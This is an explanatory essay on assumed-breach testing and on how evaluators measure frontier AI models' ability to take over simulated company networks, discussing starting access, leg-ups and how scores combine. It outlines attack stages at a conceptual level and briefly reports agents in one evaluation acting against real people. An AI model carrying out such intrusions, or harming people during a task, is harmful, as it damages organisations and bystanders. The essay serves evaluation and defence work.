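# Assumed-breach testing as a basis for measuring the cyber capability of frontier AI models

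## What an assumed-breach test is, and how models are tested for hacking ability

An assumed-breach test is a security test in which an organisation gives testers access to its internal network and they try to take control of it. Security testers have used this method for many years. More recently, evaluators of frontier AI models (the most capable models of the day) have adopted it. They place a model inside a simulated company network and score how far it gets.

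### A company network from the inside

A firm with two hundred employees might give each of them a workstation (a desktop or laptop) and an account (a name and password that carry certain rights). Its servers hold shared files, email, the payroll database and backups. Setting the rights on every machine by hand would be impractical, so the firm groups its computers and accounts into a domain, which it manages from one place, usually with Microsoft's Active Directory. Servers called domain controllers check who is logging in and what that person may do. A few people hold domain administrator accounts, which let them change almost anything on almost any machine.

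An attacker who controls the administrators' accounts controls nearly everything, a state known as domain compromise. According to CERT NZ, New Zealand's government cyber-response team, ransomware gangs seek domain administrator rights so they can reach all the relevant servers and workstations, and they also target backup servers and the control panels of security software.

Intruders rarely begin with anything so powerful. They start from a foothold, which is their first position inside the network, such as a connected machine or an ordinary user's account. Getting the foothold is called initial access, and it can happen through a stolen password or an employee who opens a malicious attachment. Intruders then find out which machines and accounts exist, and collect passwords and other credentials. Privilege escalation means gaining more rights than the account or machine first held. NIST's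 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a 2008 handbook from the US standards institute, describes two steps, from ordinary user to administrator and from system administrator to domain administrator. Lateral movement means going from one machine or account to others.

These stages do not follow a fixed order. An intruder may move sideways to a colleague's workstation, find an old password there, gain new rights with it and return to a server they could not access an hour earlier. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attacker behaviour with 14 headings, including initial access and credential access. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, warn that people often mistake the catalogue for an attack method or a test environment. It is only a classification, and its headings do not give the order of an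 attack.

The middle stages have tended to be easy because organisations put their defences at the edge of the network. Grooten (2018), in *NCSC gives important advice on lateral movement*, observed that firewalls and email filters keep most attacks out, but that many networks resemble open-plan offices on the inside. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, wrote more bluntly that nothing hinders attackers' lateral movement once they are past the perimeter. Their claim is too strong for a firm that has divided its network with internal firewalls, but it describes the problem that tests from the inside are meant to expose.

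### Four kinds of security test

Organisations pay people to attack their systems, and the broadest term for this service is penetration testing. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre defines it in *CHECK penetration testing* as a way of gaining assurance in a system's security by trying to breach some or all of it with an adversary's tools and techniques. Happe and Cito, computer scientists at TU Wien, distinguish three types of penetration testing: the vulnerability scan, the red-team exercise and the internal network test, which is another name for the assumed-breach test. The table combines their distinctions with NIST's, and its second row gives NIST's account of penetration testing in general.

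| Test | Where it starts | Goal | Secrecy | What the client learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | An automatic scanner aimed at a system, often only one | A broad list of known weaknesses, mostly without exploiting them | None; defenders easily notice it | Which weaknesses probably exist, with many false alarms |
| Penetration test | Outside or inside the network, by agreement | Getting past security features, usually by combining weaknesses | IT staff usually know | Which weaknesses an attacker could really use, and how skilled the attacker would need to be |
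| Red-team exercise | Often outside, with attempts to deceive staff | One objective that the client sets | Defenders do not know | Whether the organisation notices an intruder and responds well |
| Assumed-breach test | Inside the network | Control of the domain, and as many weaknesses as possible along the way | Anything from loud to quiet | How far an intruder could get from a modest foothold |

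To meet the goal in the last row, testers have to balance breadth and depth. They look for many weaknesses because the client will want to fix whatever they find. But one weakness seldom gives anyone control of the whole domain, so testers also have to go deep and chain several together, as Happe and Cito explain.

The decision to keep a test secret from the defenders depends mostly on cost. A team that hides from them has to slow down its scans and other actions, so a covert test takes longer and costs more. NIST reports that organisations more often choose overt tests, which also carry less risk. However, an overt test doesn't show the organisation on an ordinary day, because administrators who know about a test are more alert than usual.

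People use these labels more loosely than a table suggests, so a test's name alone does not show where the testers started. Microsoft employs people full-time to attack its live cloud infrastructure without warning the engineering and operations teams. It calls this red teaming and also counts it as part of its "assume breach" strategy, although these attackers do try to break in.

### Why organisations pay for tests that start inside

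Security testers were working from inside networks before the term "assumed breach" became popular. NIST's 2008 handbook describes assessors who work from the internal network, acting as a trusted insider or an attacker who has got past the perimeter, normally with a general user's access. The underlying idea, that a machine should not be trusted merely because of where it sits on the network, is older still. Rose and colleagues trace it to work at the US Department of Defense and to the Jericho Forum, a group that publicised it in 2004.

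Officials were saying this publicly by the end of that decade. In December 2010, after WikiLeaks published American diplomatic cables, Debora Plunkett of the National Security Agency told a conference that her agency had to build its systems "on the assumption that adversaries will get in", Fox News reported. Rash (2010), in *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step*, argued that the idea was not new, because good security had always been layered and allowed for breaches.

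Microsoft did much to give the approach its name. Its *Red Teaming* (2014), which announced a white paper on the subject, presented "Assume Breach" as a strategy and said the practices had been in place for many years without most customers knowing. According to the company's documentation, Microsoft adopted the strategy after seeing many organisations across the industry suffer breaches despite every attempt at prevention, not because its own services had been breached. It decided to treat a major security event "not as a matter of if, but when". Shinder (2016), in *Updated Microsoft Cloud Red Team White Paper*, suggested that customers consider moving resources from preventing attacks to detecting and responding to them. The British NCSC guidance quoted by Grooten also treats breaches as inevitable, stating that "an attacker with sufficient time and resources will eventually be successful".

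Microsoft still calls prevention critical, and none of these bodies concluded that it is pointless. The NCSC's goals for most of its own design work include making the first compromise difficult, limiting the impact of a compromise and making one easy to detect. An assumed-breach test is directly relevant to limiting impact, and also to detection if someone is monitoring the network during the test.

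For Microsoft, the principle is mainly a reason to rehearse. Its defenders have to find the intruders, work out what they touched and evict them, and both sides compare notes afterwards. For a firm that buys a test from outside, the argument is more about time. Happe and Cito argue that an attacker will reach the local network eventually, so testers can work more efficiently by concentrating on what the attacker does next. Efficiency matters because, as NIST points out, testers work to a schedule while attackers can take as long as they like.

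Suppose a client buys ten days of testing, and the testers spend the first eight failing to get in. The client learns that its perimeter withstood eight days of effort, but a patient criminal might well have got through by the eighth month. Only two days remain to find out what would happen after a break-in. If the client instead gives the testers an ordinary account on the first morning, they can spend all ten days testing the inside, but the client won't learn how hard it would have been to get in.

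### How evaluators test a language model

A language model takes in and produces text, so it cannot log in to a server by itself. It needs a harness, which is software that lets it run commands, keep notes and continue over many steps. The model writes a command, the harness runs it on a real or virtual computer and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes the next command. People often call the model and its harness together an agent.

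Happe and Cito built a harness of this kind for assumed-breach tests. One part has the model draw up a plan as a branching to-do list and pick the next task. Another part has the model carry out that task by running commands on a machine inside the network, and the findings go back into the plan. The target was Game of Active Directory, a public practice network that its makers filled with weaknesses for people to train on. The agent took over user accounts there without human intervention. In 2025 Happe and Cito claimed this as a first demonstration of its kind, but evaluators have since recorded much stronger results.

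Evaluators usually limit each attempt with a token budget, the most text that the model may read and write. Tokens are fragments of text about as long as a short word. The budget limits the model roughly as the ten days limited the human testers. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed 2.5 million tokens for its easier exercises, 50 million for harder ones and 100 million for an attack on a whole simulated network.

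Those exercises come in two main formats. A capture-the-flag task, or CTF, is a self-contained hacking puzzle that is solved by finding a string of characters, the flag, hidden on a vulnerable computer. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the institute's methods, Ghanem (2025) explains that CTFs are attractive because a program can grade an attempt by comparing two strings. Human hackers solve the same puzzles for sport and training, so for public tasks an evaluator can also see how long people took.

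A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines, built for attack or defence exercises. According to Ghanem, a good range represents the systems that the evaluator worries about, has a layout that an agent must explore and sometimes backtrack through, and can detect effects other than the agent finding a hidden string. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Builders commonly include a planted route, a chain of deliberate weaknesses that ensures at least one path to the goal exists. They may also include active defence, meaning people or software that watch the network during the attack and respond to it, but The Last Ones has none.

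AISI reached this format in stages. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that it has evaluated frontier models since November 2023, and describes its cyber work as progressing from probing models in chat to CTFs and then to multi-step simulations. Ghanem gives a slightly different account of the early work, in which the cyber team largely skipped the graded question lists common in 2023 and commissioned its own CTFs before adapting any public ones. By February 2025, most of the team's commissions were for ranges. By March 2026, AISI had tested seven models on two ranges, and in April it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. Harder ranges followed, with advice from the NCSC, though AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations for a time after agents in one of them acted against real people, according to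 its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, dated 1 December 2026, reports the newest result. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route, and the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run with their cyber safeguards switched off.

The institute starts models inside the network for much the same reason that human testers give. When a listener asked in 2025 whether the ranges included tricking employees out of their passwords, Ghanem answered that the team assumed initial access because there are many ways to get it, and they wanted to know whether a model could then find its way around the network and expand its access. AISI included the same assumption in its conclusion from The Last Ones, judging that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly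 defended company systems on its own "where access to a network has been gained".

How much a statement like that means depends on what access, information and tools the evaluator granted at the start, and on whether the evaluator scored single steps, captured accounts, or only control of the whole domain. It also depends on what the score shows about an attack on a real company, whose network was not built as a target and whose staff may be watching for intruders.

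## The starting access an evaluator grants

AISI limited its conclusion about company networks to attackers who already have access, but how much work an attacker has left depends on how they got in. An intruder who plugs a laptop into a socket in an empty meeting room has full control of the laptop but no account in the company's domain. One who gets an accountant to open a malicious attachment has the accountant's workstation and rights, but has to cope with the security software the firm runs there. One who breaks into a public web server may control it completely but find that a firewall separates it from every other machine.

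An evaluator who starts a model "inside" a network has to choose where in the network it starts, which credentials it has, what it knows about the target, which tools are on its machine and which rules it has to follow.

### What a start consists of

Position is the machine where the attack begins, and it matters mostly because of what that machine can reach. Happe and Cito put their attacking machine on the same virtual network as the five Windows servers of Game of Active Directory, so it could contact any of them directly. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes eight simulated company networks from Fudan University, each with 15 to 23 machines spread over three to seven smaller networks. The builders deliberately restricted connections between these smaller networks, so an agent cannot scan everything from where it starts and has to take over one machine to see the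 next group.

An evaluator can grant anything from no credentials to an administrator's password, and the ordinary user's access that NIST describes falls in between. An account with more privileges than an ordinary user's, such as one that manages a group of servers, would let a model skip much of the privilege escalation that the test is supposed to measure.

The access an evaluator grants can include knowledge, such as the range of network addresses in use, the names of employees and a map of the network. Happe and Cito supplied a list of likely usernames to represent what an attacker would already have gathered from public sources. The practice network's fictional employees come from a television series, and an earlier published walk-through used a similar list compiled from the Internet Movie Database.

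A model may also have knowledge that the evaluator did not intend to give it. Game of Active Directory is public, so its passwords could be in a model's training data. Happe and Cito reasoned that a model that had memorized such details would take shortcuts, such as using a well-known password it had not yet found in the network. They searched their logs for such shortcuts and found none. They tested only two OpenAI models from 2024, so anyone who runs a newer model on the same network would have to repeat the check.

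When a model succeeds with a custom tool, some of the credit belongs to whoever built the tool, and an attacker without it might not get the same result. In January 2026, Anthropic's *AI models are showing a greater ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities* reported that current Claude models could carry out multistage attacks on networks with dozens of machines using only standard, open-source tools, whereas earlier generations had needed custom ones.

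The last of the starting conditions is the rules of engagement, which set out the targets and actions that are off limits. These rules can make a test harder by closing off an easy route, or easier by keeping the model from wasting time.

### How security testers put it in writing

European banks have some of the most detailed public rules on these matters. The European Central Bank publishes TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-based Ethical Red Teaming), a framework for attacks that banks and other financial firms commission on their own live systems. According to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025), EU law requires significant banks to undergo such a test at least every three years, and the central bank has adopted TIBER-EU for these tests. The legal detail is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation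 (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which mirrors the framework and uses the term threat-led penetration testing.

These are red-team exercises hidden from the bank's defenders. The testers usually have to get in, move through the systems and get out. The active phase lasts at least twelve weeks. A small control team of insiders manages the test, and test managers from the public authority oversee it.

Before the attack begins, the testers write a plan that the control team and the authority must both approve. It must list the techniques the testers may and may not use, including ethical limits on deceiving staff. It must also give the prerequisites for each expected route of attack and cover any extra information or resources the testers need. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) adds that the plan should indicate what inside information the bank has shared. The plan therefore has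 a place for the testers' position, credentials, knowledge, tools and rules.

Whatever the plan contains, the Commission's regulation prohibits testers from destroying equipment without authorisation, changing data or systems in an uncontrolled way, deliberately interrupting a critical function, or bringing in systems outside the agreed scope without permission. These bans are necessary because the testers attack the bank's live systems, where a mistake could stop payments.

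The framework also lets a bank tell the testers about its people, processes and systems, as long as it is clear that an advanced attacker could have found out the same things, given more time and no legal or moral scruples. The ECB (2025) encourages banks to share this information, on the grounds that those which share more tend to learn more. The condition is useful outside banking too. A list of employees' names meets it easily, since anyone can collect names from the web, but an administrator's password would need a better justification.

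### Help for testers who are stuck

Even with twelve weeks, testers sometimes get stuck where a criminal, who has no deadline and ignores the law, might eventually have got through. The bank's control team can then give them a "leg-up", the EU rules' term for assistance or information that lets testers continue along a route when they cannot advance on their own and have no reasonable alternative.

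The European Commission distinguishes leg-ups that give testers information, such as how an internal system works, from leg-ups that give them access, such as an account or a connection to the internal network. If testers fail for weeks to get in from outside and then receive such a connection, the rest of the exercise is in effect an assumed-breach test.

*Leg-ups in TIBER testing*, the security firm mnemonic's account of its own work, gives an example of how small the help can be. The testers had taken over a server where some powerful administrators occasionally logged in, and they could have gone further once a particular one did. Waiting for that login was not feasible, so the control team found another administrator with exactly the same group memberships and had that person log in. The firm thinks this saved time without making the test less realistic, which seems right, since the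 first administrator would probably have logged in eventually.

Other kinds of help would spoil the test. The ECB rules out giving testers direct access to the flags or switching off security controls. (A flag here is an objective inside a critical system, not a hidden string.) For each possible leg-up, the written plan should state what the help is, who will grant it, by when and how. The control team must prepare it without alerting the defenders. If the testers later need help that is not in the plan, the control team and the test managers must both approve it.

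The testers log each leg-up, and their final report must list the leg-ups they received and the flags they did and did not reach. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) also includes the leg-ups in the plain-language summary for senior managers. The bank lists them again in the summary it sends to the authority.

The ECB wants testers' actions logged so that both sides can replay the attack afterwards and the final report has evidence. Leg-ups also need to be recorded because testers sometimes get one after the bank has defended itself successfully. Suppose testers spend five weeks failing to get in, receive an ordinary employee's account as a leg-up, and control the payment system four weeks later. If the report omits the leg-up, the board will conclude that attackers can get from the internet to the payment system. It would make different spending decisions if it knew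 that the outer defences had held for five weeks and that one stolen account could still be enough to defeat the inner ones.

### What model evaluators have published

Model evaluators have no comparable rules for describing the starting access, and the detail they give varies considerably. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the ranges start after initial access. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes chains of attack that "begin at the point of initial network access". Neither post specifies whether this access is to a machine, an account or both. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by AISI staff, specifies the tools, which come with Kali Linux, a free operating system that includes many security-testing programs.

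The table compares The Last Ones with Happe and Cito's experiment and with the Fudan post-exploitation tasks, which cover what an attacker does after the first break-in.

| | Happe and Cito | The Last Ones (AISI) | Post-exploitation tasks (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Full control of an attacker's machine on the same network as the targets | Inside a company network of about 20 machines; the posts do not specify the starting machine | An entry point to the internal network; unclear whether the agent already controls it |
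| Credentials | None for the domain | Unstated in the posts | None at the lowest level of information; the highest level may reveal where to find leaked ones |
| Knowledge | Address range, server addresses and likely usernames | Unstated in the posts | The address of the entry point, then a network map, then specific weaknesses |
| Tools | Kali Linux, with advice on running some programs | Kali Linux with extra security tools | Common Kali Linux tools, some additions and brief instructions |
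| Rules | Some addresses and methods off limits | Unstated in the posts | None in the description of the three levels |

AISI presumably has the missing details on file but does not include them in its posts. Under the EU rules, the authority could not approve a bank's test plan with so many gaps.

The starting access that Happe and Cito grant is the easiest to reconstruct. Their guide to repeating the experiment, *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks? — RCR Report* (2026), describes the Kali machine as the starting point for all attacks. The harness logs in to it with full administrative rights, but these apply only to the attacker's own machine and give the model no privileges in the domain. In one run, the model's early instructions to itself included a note that it had not yet collected any credentials or identified any individual accounts.

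Some of Happe and Cito's rules resemble the ones a client would set, or a careful attacker's habits. The model had to stay within a given range of addresses and leave the machines that managed the experiment alone. It could not guess passwords by repeatedly trying to log in to live accounts, because real attackers avoid a method that defenders notice and that locks people out. Other rules had more to do with keeping the experiment moving. In earlier trials the model had installed an automatic vulnerability scanner whose database would have taken hours to update, so Happe and Cito banned such scanners. They also banned programs with a graphical or interactive screen because the harness could not operate them. They observe that the instructions as a whole are much like those in certification exams for human testers.

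Evaluators can also enforce a rule by changing the network. The attacking machine in this experiment had a second network card, which gave it internet access for software updates. As Happe and Cito point out in their guide, disabling the card stops the model's commands from reaching systems outside the laboratory. Unlike a written ban, this works even if the model disobeys instructions.

Liu and colleagues were less clear about where the agent starts but more systematic about what it is told. They describe post-exploitation as using an initial foothold to spread through a network, which suggests that the agent already has access to the first machine. Yet they also say the tasks test whether an agent can establish internal access, and at the lowest level the agent receives only an address to start from. In one worked example, the agent must first break into a company wiki. The paper therefore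 leaves unclear how much of the first break-in the agents had to do themselves.

An agent may get one of three levels of information: the entry point's address alone, the address and a map of the internal network, or both of these plus details of actual weaknesses. The details can include catalogue numbers of publicly known vulnerabilities, misconfigurations and the locations of exposed credentials. The best system's success rate rose from 31.7% at the lowest level to 46.3% with more concrete hints. The ECB's condition helps in judging whether such hints are fair. A patient intruder could draw up a network map, so granting one mostly saves time. A list of the weaknesses that will work is closer to what a disloyal employee could provide. That threat is real but rarer, so a result at that level should not be taken to represent intruders in general.

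These hints are a little like information leg-ups, but the agent gets them at the start, whether or not it would have needed them. AISI, by contrast, gives very little feedback during an attempt. In the data that McFadyen and colleagues used, the harness reported whether a model had completed the task but gave no sign of partial progress, so the model had to work out for itself whether a step had been useful.

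Leg-ups could help AISI work out why a model stalls partway through a test. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, kept pace with a stronger Anthropic model as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI acknowledges that such a stall has at least two possible explanations. The model may have lacked the skill for one step, or it may have been unable to keep a long plan going. An evaluator could investigate by giving the model the result of the failed step, such as a missing password, and letting it continue. If it then completed the next eight steps, the obstacle was probably a single skill. The assisted steps would need a separate score, for the same reason that a bank's report has to list its leg-ups.

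### A place on the network and a valid account

An evaluator can fairly describe a model as starting inside the network if it has either an ordinary employee's account or a connected machine without credentials, but the work ahead is quite different. An employee's account has few privileges, but the domain recognises it, so the model can log in, open shared folders and look up colleagues, groups and computers in the company directory. A model with only a connected machine can see which computers respond, but it must first obtain a credential because the domain controllers will normally refuse most of its requests.

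In Happe and Cito's experiment, the model had to gain its own first foothold in the domain. It started with access to the network but not to the domain, although the phrase "assumed breach" might suggest that it already had both. Their practice network simulates employees at work, and they say attackers commonly exploit such activity to get into a domain. They measured success by the number of accounts that the model fully compromised, so an evaluator who supplies an ordinary account at the outset gives the model something that would have counted as a success in their experiment.

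The starting access an evaluator grants could change a model's score considerably. Suppose a model has a chance *a* of obtaining its first account when it starts with only a network connection, and a chance *d* of getting from an ordinary account to control of the domain. If every route passes through an ordinary account, the model's chance of compromising the domain is *d* when it starts with an account and *a* × *d* when it starts without one. If *a* is 40% and *d* is 50%, the same model on the same network succeeds 50% of the time with an account and 20% of the time without one. Someone who saw only the two published figures might conclude that they came from different models, one two and a half times as capable as the other.

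The real gap could be larger or smaller. A model that uses half its token budget to get the first account has less left for the rest, so its chance of finishing from there would be lower than *d*. But some networks have a badly maintained server that gives an intruder high privileges without an employee's account, so starting without one would hardly matter there.

Starting with an account has drawbacks too. Happe and Cito's model had its own machine, where it could install and run any software. An intruder on an accountant's workstation has valid credentials but may be unable to install anything, and the firm's security software may react to unfamiliar programs. The two starts also represent different break-ins. Starting with a separate machine resembles planting a device in the building, a method that TIBER-EU tests may include with suitable safeguards. Starting with an account represents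 the access that a successful phishing email would provide. A firm that worries mainly about stolen passwords would learn more from a test that starts with an account, while a firm with many visitors and unguarded network sockets might prefer one that starts with a separate machine.

Liu and colleagues gave their agents different amounts of information about the same networks, and an evaluator could vary credentials in the same way. The evaluator would run one model on one network several times with no account and several times with an ordinary one, keeping the machine, tools, rules and token budget the same. The difference between the two success rates would show how much of the model's difficulty lay in getting the first account.

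## What is left unmeasured when the attack starts inside

The evaluator connects the model to the company's network, even in tests where the model has to find its own first account. A real intruder has to get that connection first. An assumed-breach score therefore estimates the probability that a model takes control of the domain, given that it already has a foothold.

### From a foothold to a whole attack

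Let F stand for getting a foothold and D for taking control of the domain. Nobody can control the domain without first getting some foothold in the network, so the chance of a whole attack is

P(whole attack) = P(F) × P(D | F)

where P(D | F) means the chance of D given F. An assumed-breach test gives an estimate of P(D | F) and no information about P(F).

Suppose an AI agent has a 10% chance of getting into a particular firm's network and, once inside, a 60% chance of taking over the domain. The whole attack then succeeds 6% of the time. A second agent that gets in twice as often but is no better once inside would succeed 12% of the time. Both agents would score 60% on an assumed-breach test, even though the second is twice as likely to complete the whole attack. The score still sets an upper limit, because even an agent that always got in would succeed only 60% of the time.

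The formula requires both figures to describe the same attacker, network and kind of foothold, and published figures rarely do. Entry and takeover don't have to be independent.

An attacker may obtain a worse foothold than the one an evaluator grants. Suppose an agent breaks in 10% of the time, and reaches the domain 60% of the time when a test starts it with an ordinary employee's account. If every break-in yielded such an account, the whole attack would succeed 6% of the time. But suppose half of the break-ins instead yield a web server that a firewall separates from everything else, and the agent reaches the domain from there only 10% of the time. Its average chance from a foothold is then 35%, and the whole attack succeeds 3.5% of the time.

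Multiplying the average chance of entry by the average chance of takeover can also give the wrong answer, because firms that are easy to enter may be easy to take over too. Suppose an agent attacks 100 firms, 50 careless and 50 careful. It enters half of the careless firms and takes over 80% of those it enters. It enters 10% of the careful firms and takes over 20% of those. The average chance of entry is 30% and the average chance of takeover from a foothold is 50%, which multiply to 15%. But the agent actually takes over 21 firms, 20 of the 25 careless firms it enters and one of the five careful ones. The product is too low because most of the firms the agent enters are careless. An evaluator who models a range on the average firm would make the same mistake.

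Multiplying the averages can also overstate the risk. This happens if some firms spend their whole budget on the perimeter and leave the inside open, because the hardest networks to enter are then the easiest to cross.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives two estimates of the probability that an attack succeeds, and one is about seven times the other. The lower estimate divides an attack on a company's domain into eight phases and gives each a probability of success, assuming the earlier phases have succeeded. Initial access gets 60%, privilege escalation 70% and lateral movement 65%, and the product of all eight is 8.4%. The higher estimate, 60%, comes from The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, after completing it in three in an earlier evaluation.

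Anterola and colleagues treat the two figures as estimates of the same quantity and leave the discrepancy open. The quantities aren't quite the same, because the range fixes how the attacker gets in. But leaving initial access out of the eight-phase product raises it only from 8.4% to about 14%, so most of the gap must have other causes. One likely cause is that the phase probabilities come from expert estimates about ransomware attacks on smaller firms, which had little to do with this model or this range.

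The distinction matters more when they estimate harm. For attacks on company domains, they multiply 5,000 additional attempts a year by the 60% success rate from the range and by $4 million per success, which gives $12 billion. If those attempts begin outside the firms, the calculation leaves out the chance of getting in. Multiplying by their own 60% for initial access would reduce the total to $7.2 billion. They stress that all these inputs are illustrative, but anyone who puts an assumed-breach score into a risk model can leave out the same step without noticing.

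### A study that scores both halves

In June 2026, Liu and colleagues at Fudan University published results for both web exploitation, a common way into a company, and spreading through the company's network. They tested six systems, each a model with a harness.

For the web tasks, an agent received the address of a working web application and had to find and exploit as many flaws as it could. The 15 applications contained 110 flaws: 18 previously undisclosed, 56 publicly known and 36 that the researchers added. To score, the agent had to submit a demonstration that attacked the right part of the application and caused a specified effect, such as revealing a secret value from a database. Agents had 150 steps per application.

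The post-exploitation tasks used the eight simulated company networks and allowed agents 500 steps because the attacks were longer. Agents proved they had taken over a machine by leaving a marker file on it. Of the 156 machines, 113 were decoys or supporting machines that played no part in the planned routes.

The table shows average success rates over three attempts. For the company networks, "most hints" means the network map and details of the weaknesses. For the web tasks, it means a list of the pages with flaws and the type of each flaw.

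| System | Web exploitation, no hints | Web exploitation, most hints | Post-exploitation, no hints | Post-exploitation, most hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with Codex | 16.1% | 33.0% | 31.7% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code | 14.5% | 23.9% | 15.0% | 30.1% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max with Qwen Code | 12.4% | 20.0% | 13.0% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Claude Code | 8.2% | 20.6% | 12.2% | 16.2% |
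| GLM-5.1 with Claude Code | 8.2% | 14.8% | 11.4% | 14.7% |
| Kimi-2.6 with Kimi Code | 3.0% | 10.0% | 5.7% | 13.0% |

The product of GPT-5.5's 16.1% and 31.7%, about 5%, is not a valid estimate of its chance of completing a whole attack.

The 16.1% is the share of known flaws that the agent exploited, but an intruder needs only one useful flaw to get in. Over three attempts, GPT-5.5 found at least one flaw in 12 of the 15 applications. But many of the flaws would not have given it a foothold. Some let an attacker run code in another visitor's browser or read private information, but not take over the server.

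The 31.7% is the average share of the planned compromise that the agent achieved, not its chance of taking over a whole network. An agent could reach that figure by getting about a third of the way through every network, or by finishing about a third of them and making no progress on the rest.

The post-exploitation tasks also include some entry, because the agent is instructed to break into an exposed machine before working inward. Multiplying their success rate by a web score would therefore count entry twice. The 15 applications are also not the entry points to the eight networks, so the two rates don't describe successive stages of a single attack.

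Comparing the separate scores is still useful. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were nearly level on the web tasks, but GPT-5.5 scored twice as high in the company networks. The comparison is rough because Liu and colleagues excluded twelve runs in which Opus refused to continue for safety reasons, and newer models have overtaken both. Even so, it suggests that an evaluator can't infer how well a model breaks in from how well it operates once inside.

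The effects of the hints also suggest that the obstacles differ between the web tasks and the company networks. On the web tasks, telling GPT-5.5 which pages had flaws doubled its score to 32.1%, and adding the type of flaw made hardly any difference. Its main difficulty was finding where to look. It detected 35% of the flaws two interactions from the starting page but only 11% of those six away. In the company networks, a map raised its score by less than one percentage point, while details of specific weaknesses added almost 14 more. Agents there often failed to search a captured machine for passwords that would have let them get further.

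Liu and colleagues tested only some forms of initial access. They left out phishing and other ways of deceiving employees, as well as attacks on Windows domains, so the study's entry score can't supply the missing P(F) for a range like The Last Ones.

### Whether getting in holds attackers back

Evaluators who skip initial access can argue that many attackers don't find it difficult. Criminals can buy stolen credentials, or buy access from brokers who break into companies and sell it. The nine attack scenarios that Anterola and colleagues consider include one that starts with stolen credentials and one that starts with access bought from a broker. An attacker can also try several routes. If phishing has a 30% chance of working against a firm and exploiting a flaw in its software has a 20% chance (invented figures again), and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1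 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%.

Attackers who don't care which firm they attack have a further advantage. Someone with only a 2% chance of entering any one firm has an 87% chance of entering at least one across 100 independent attempts on similar firms. A ransomware gang that works this way is likely to get in somewhere, and the damage it causes then depends on what it can do once inside, which is roughly what an assumed-breach test measures.

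The argument is weaker for an attacker who wants one particular, well-defended organisation. There may be no access for sale, and each failed attempt to break in could alert the defenders. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's effects on the security of critical infrastructure, concludes that frontier models lower the expertise attackers need but that attackers still need access to the target.

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that the main cyber risk from frontier AI is a sharp drop in the time, money or skill needed for stages of an attack that used to require a lot of them. These requirements keep out attackers who can't meet them, so a model that greatly reduces them could increase the number of attacks even if it invents nothing new.

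They divide an attack into seven stages, using a scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin:

1. reconnaissance, or learning about the target
2. weaponization, or preparing the malicious program or message
3. delivery
4. exploitation of a weakness
5. installation of something that keeps the attacker's access
6. command and control, or communicating with the captured machines
7. actions on objectives, such as stealing data or disrupting a service

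Their method begins with a set of typical attacks, which they compare to the basket of goods economists use to measure inflation. They chose seven types, including phishing, malware and attacks on previously unknown flaws, based on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They then look for bottlenecks, meaning stages that are especially hard or costly for the attacker. For each bottleneck, they select tests of whether a model makes the work faster, more reliable or less dependent on expertise. Finally, they combine the results into a score for how much the model lowers the cost of attacks.

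To check where the bottlenecks were, ten offensive security experts at Google estimated the cost of repeating thirteen major attacks without AI. The attacks, all from 2010 or later, included Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. On average, weaponization accounted for 36% of the cost, reconnaissance for 19%, exploitation for 10% and delivery for 8%.

Those four stages add up to 73%, and much of that work happens before the attacker has a foothold. On these estimates, a test that starts inside could leave out more than half the cost of a major attack. The exact share is uncertain because intruders also explore the network and exploit weaknesses after they get in. Famous state-backed operations are also a poor guide to what a criminal spends attacking a firm with two hundred employees. And a high cost doesn't necessarily make a stage's success uncertain, since a government may be able to pay it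 easily.

The first model that Rodriguez and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 11 of 50 CTF tasks, a result that is now only of historical interest. Because their design tests each stage of an attack separately, it can show that a model reduces the resources an attacker needs for one stage, but not whether the model can use what it learned in one stage during the next. Cyber ranges avoid this limitation.

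Some evidence suggests that AI helps attackers considerably with getting in. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built models of nine different attacks and estimated how AI changes each part, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The estimated benefit was largest for three of the 14 ATT&CK tactics: initial access, execution (running malicious code) and impact (the damage at the end). These figures were estimated rather than measured, and they varied widely. Nine human experts supplied them for one of the attacks, and language models playing the part of experts supplied the rest.

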